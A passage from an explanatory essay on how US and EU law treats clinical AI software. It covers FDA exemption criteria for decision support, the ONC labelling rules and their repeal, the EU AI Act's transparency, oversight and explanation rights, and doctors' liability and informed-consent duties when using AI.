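The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) authority to regulate AI software as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can check the software's recommendations. Congress set this criterion in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a device. Companies have an incentive to meet it because they can supply exempt software to hospitals without FDA review.

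### The four criteria

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists four criteria, and software has to meet all of them to be exempt:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
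3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The Act does not define "basis". The FDA published its interpretation in 2022 and revised it on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comments first. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call this unusual for changes of this size. The FDA replaced the revision on 29 January with a version that made a minor correction. The guidance is not binding, but companies can use it to see which software the FDA intends to regulate.

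In 2022 the FDA interpreted the third criterion as excluding software that gives one specific answer, including a risk score for a particular disease. It now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA also moved its limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, reasoning that a clinician making an urgent decision has no time to review the basis of a recommendation. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions is unchanged, and it still has not explained when a decision counts as urgent.

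### What "basis" means

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers give clinicians:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the information it needs about each patient, and how to obtain it
- a plain-language account of the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
- anything relevant about the particular patient, such as missing or unexpected values

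Nearly all of this is functional understanding. Dr Hall, who had read the formula for the pneumonia score but knew nothing else about the score, would lack most of this understanding. The recommendations apply to software of any complexity, including proprietary software, so a developer does not have to publish a network's weights.

The FDA also wants clinicians to see how the software applied its logic to the individual patient, for example how it matched the patient's record to the criteria in a guideline. One of its examples is a program trained on 100,000 cases that analyses the medical record to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The program fails the fourth criterion because its developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, the mix of patients in the data or the variables that most influenced the recommendation. If the program were a neural network, a list of those variables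 would be a post-hoc explanation. The guidance sets no standard for how accurate such a list must be.

Functional understanding may also not achieve the criterion's aim, because the Act exempts only software that clinicians are not meant to rely on primarily. A clinician who knows that a black box is right 95% of the time, and for which patients it tends to fail, understands it well enough to use it, but that knowledge is a reason to rely on it. Clinicians need enough medical information to reach their own judgement.

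### A risk score and an image classifier

One example is software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and BNP, a hormone measured in the blood. It meets the first criterion because it uses a finished laboratory result rather than the raw signal from the instrument. It meets the second because doctors ordinarily use this kind of information. Its single answer is a problem under the third criterion, but the FDA lists this software as an example of what it will not regulate. The developer must describe the inputs, the data and the validation to meet the fourth.

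The FDA would regulate the same software if it predicted a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours, even if the formula were just as simple. It would also regulate a version that used genetic variants with no established relevance to the prediction.

Whether a clinician can understand the software matters only if its inputs meet the first criterion. A network that classifies photographs of moles fails this criterion because it analyses a medical image, even if a dermatologist could follow every step from the pixels to the diagnosis. A program that only measured the size of a lump on a scan would also fail, but one that worked from the radiologist's written report could pass.

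Urgency can also make software a device. The FDA lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device, though such software may use only ordinary medical records. On this reading, Epic's first sepsis model, which used a readable formula, and Duke's neural network would both count as devices.

Software that fails the test is still legal, but the FDA regulates it as a device and can authorise it even if doctors cannot understand how it reaches its recommendations. The law therefore requires either that clinicians can review a recommendation for themselves or that the FDA oversees the product. FDA oversight resembles London's proposal to trust tested systems, but the testing is often weaker than London wants. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, and that randomised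 trials supported fewer than 2% of cleared devices.

### Labels for predictive tools in health records

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covers the electronic record systems that hospitals use. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies these systems, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, developers of certified systems have had to provide 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supply. They include who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, its training data, its performance in validation and its known risks. Developers also have to analyse and reduce each tool's risks and publish a summary of how they do so.

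The result resembles the Model Facts label for Sepsis Watch and provides functional understanding. It covers language models as well as risk scores. But ONC's *What New CDS Regulation Means for You* (2024) explains that clinicians have no duty to read the attributes and that each hospital decides who can see them. Developers may also enter "unknown" for some attributes. ONC advises clinicians to consider a missing answer when judging the tool's quality.

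These duties are about to end. ONC's proposed HTI-5 rule would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and all the requirements for AI labels. The final version, published on 28 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria but still ends the label requirements and the duty to manage risks. Its main effective date is 28 December 2026 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*), so developers have to comply with HTI-1 until then. The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

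Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that ONC gave three reasons for removing the labels: clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the labels' main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

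That objection is a good one, because hospital committees may have used the labels even though doctors ignored them. A doctor with a sick patient has little time to study 31 facts about a program, but a committee can study them before buying it and compare the promised performance with the results.

Developers who want the Cures Act exemption still need to give clinicians much of the same information. But the FDA doesn't review exempt software, so it may never check whether the information is there. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 facts in their contracts, ask for them again with every update, and keep their own records of overridden alerts and reversed outputs.

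The essay illustrates the value of such records with a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. Discovering this required a record of both decisions but no knowledge of how the AI worked.

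### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union (EU) puts more of its requirements into a single law, the AI Act of 2024. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* says this covers the vast majority of AI-enabled medical devices.

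Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may be unsafe and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They need to describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable", so a black box can comply if its instructions are good enough.

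Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its capabilities and limitations, notice when it is malfunctioning, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. This is close to the functional understanding that airline pilots need. However, being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In the experiment in Pakistan, planted errors lowered doctors' scores even after 20 hours of training in AI.

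Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The organisation has to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but not the network's internal steps.

The European Commission's *Article 86* limits the right to an explanation to systems listed in the AI Act's Annex III. The list includes software that sorts emergency patients by urgency or determines eligibility for public health services, but it excludes most medical devices, which are high-risk for a different reason. Under Article 86, a patient whom triage software wrongly placed at the back of the queue could ask for an explanation, but a woman whose cancer a radiologist missed after a neural network gave her mammogram a low score could not.

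In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, and the EU adopted the change in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarises the new timetable:

| | Systems listed in Annex III | Other AI medical devices that need outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Not covered |

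Article 86 already formally applies, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether patients can use the right it grants before then. The EU's older medical device regulations also still apply, and they require instructions for use.

European data protection law gives people another right, to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made solely by automated means. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a contract because of an automated credit check. The court said that a complicated formula would not be an adequate explanation, but that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. Such an explanation addresses the second of the three tests of functional understanding, predicting a change. The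 right seldom helps patients, though, because a doctor usually makes the final decision.

### Following or ignoring the AI

These laws mostly place duties on developers and organisations. A doctor's own legal duty comes mainly from negligence law. In the United States, an injured patient generally must show that the doctor's care fell below what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have provided, and that this caused the injury.

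In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out what this standard implies when a doctor uses AI. The table shows the four situations in which the patient comes to harm:

| The AI recommends | The doctor | What went wrong | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Follows it | Standard care was wrong for this patient | No |
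| Standard care | Rejects it | The AI was right | Yes |
| Unusual care | Follows it | The AI was wrong | Yes |
| Unusual care | Rejects it | The AI was right | No |

These results depend only on whether the doctor provided standard care, so the safest course for a doctor is to use AI to confirm what other doctors would do anyway. As with sepsis alerts, advice that only confirms what clinicians already think adds little.

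Jurors may be more forgiving. In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues reported an experiment in which 2,000 American adults each read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors gained no similar advantage by rejecting the advice. The scenarios were short and included no lawyers or expert witnesses, so the results are only a rough guide to a trial.

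The standard of care can also change. If most radiologists come to use AI, one who refuses to may be negligent. Courts have occasionally required more of doctors than their profession does. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington State Supreme Court found ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a simple, harmless glaucoma test to a woman in her early thirties, although experts on both sides agreed that doctors did not routinely test people under 40. The decision is unusual, but a patient could similarly argue that a doctor was negligent for not using a cheap, well-tested AI system.

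Negligence law requires doctors to know when to use their equipment and when its results are unreliable, but not normally how it works inside. If a label warns that ink on the skin causes errors in a mole classifier, a dermatologist who photographs a marked mole and trusts the result will find it hard to defend the decision. Better labels therefore improve doctors' functional understanding but also expose them to more liability.

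The Cures Act exemption may have a similar effect. A company that sells software on the understanding that doctors will review every recommendation can argue that the doctor was responsible for catching any error. This is fair if doctors can realistically catch the error, but much less fair if the software also gives a convincing, incorrect explanation, since experiments give little reason to expect explanations to help doctors reject wrong advice.

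When an AI system makes an error that no reasonable doctor could have caught, the patient may have to sue the manufacturer and prove that a black box was defective. A new EU product liability directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the patient shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect. This makes the case easier to prove without requiring anyone to explain the network.

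### What a patient has to know

Before treatment, doctors have to give patients enough information to make a decision. About half of American states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would, and most of the others require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. The United Kingdom adopted a version of the second standard in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery's doctor had not told her that, as a small woman with diabetes, she had a 9–10% risk of her baby's shoulders getting stuck during birth. They did, and her son was severely disabled. The UK Supreme Court held that the doctor should have told her about the risk and discussed a caesarean section.

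Both standards mainly concern information about risks, benefits and alternatives. Patients can consent to an MRI scan without learning how the magnet works. By analogy, a patient considering a biopsy after an AI reading would need to know how likely cancer is, what the biopsy involves and what could happen without it.

The law is less clear on whether doctors must mention the AI at all. Glenn Cohen concluded in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that existing American law probably did not require this in most cases. Some states have since passed their own laws. Since September 2025, for example, Texas has required practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. Disclosure lets patients ask questions, but it does not tell them how often the AI is wrong.

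Blackman and Veerapen compare an unexplained AI output with an idiopathic disease, one that has no known cause. Patients can consent to treatment for such a disease, so consent does not require a complete causal explanation. But the two cases differ in a way that could matter to patients. A doctor who diagnoses an idiopathic disease can usually say which findings support the diagnosis and which other causes tests have ruled out. With a black box, the doctor may not know which findings led to the output.

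### Whether reliability counts as a reason

Many people think that doctors also owe patients reasons, whatever the law of consent requires. Suppose a patient asks why she needs a biopsy and the doctor answers that the computer recommended it. This gives her no facts about her body to question and no way to find out if the computer has made a mistake. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed adding explicability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics, which are respecting patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and being just. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed publications on this debate and found that Floridi and London had become the leading figures on opposite sides. They found no consensus and no trend towards one.

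Supporters of explanation also appeal to evidence-based medicine, which asks doctors to combine the best research with their own expertise and the patient's wishes. They argue that doctors can't do this with an output they can't interpret. Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors can examine how developers built and tested a black box. They also object that critics often write as if a doctor using AI would use nothing else. In practice, the doctor can examine the patient, order more tests and disagree with the AI.

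On this view, evidence of reliability is itself a reason. A radiologist could tell a woman, "About one in sixteen women with this score turn out to have cancer within two years, so I would like to take more images." That describes the risk and a way to reduce the uncertainty, and she can weigh both. It is a better answer than a heatmap she cannot interpret. Doctors give reasons of this kind whenever they recommend a drug because it worked in trials. (The figure of one in sixteen comes from Norway, so the radiologist would need to know whether it holds locally.)

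This works less well when patients have grounds to think the figure does not apply to them. A woman who has had breast surgery may ask whether the AI has mistaken the scar for a tumour. The radiologist can answer by comparing the marked area with earlier mammograms, without knowing how the network processed the image. If a risk score used the wrong blood pressure, the patient can correct it only if someone tells her which measurements went into the score. Both patients need reasons specific to their own cases, which a full account of the computation would not supply.

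Reliability is even less adequate when the AI recommends a treatment, because the recommendation may contain a value judgement. In the chemotherapy example from Véliz and colleagues, whether a longer life is worth the pain cannot be determined from the AI's accuracy. The doctor has to know which outcome the developers chose to aim for, so that the patient can decide whether it is the one that matters to her.
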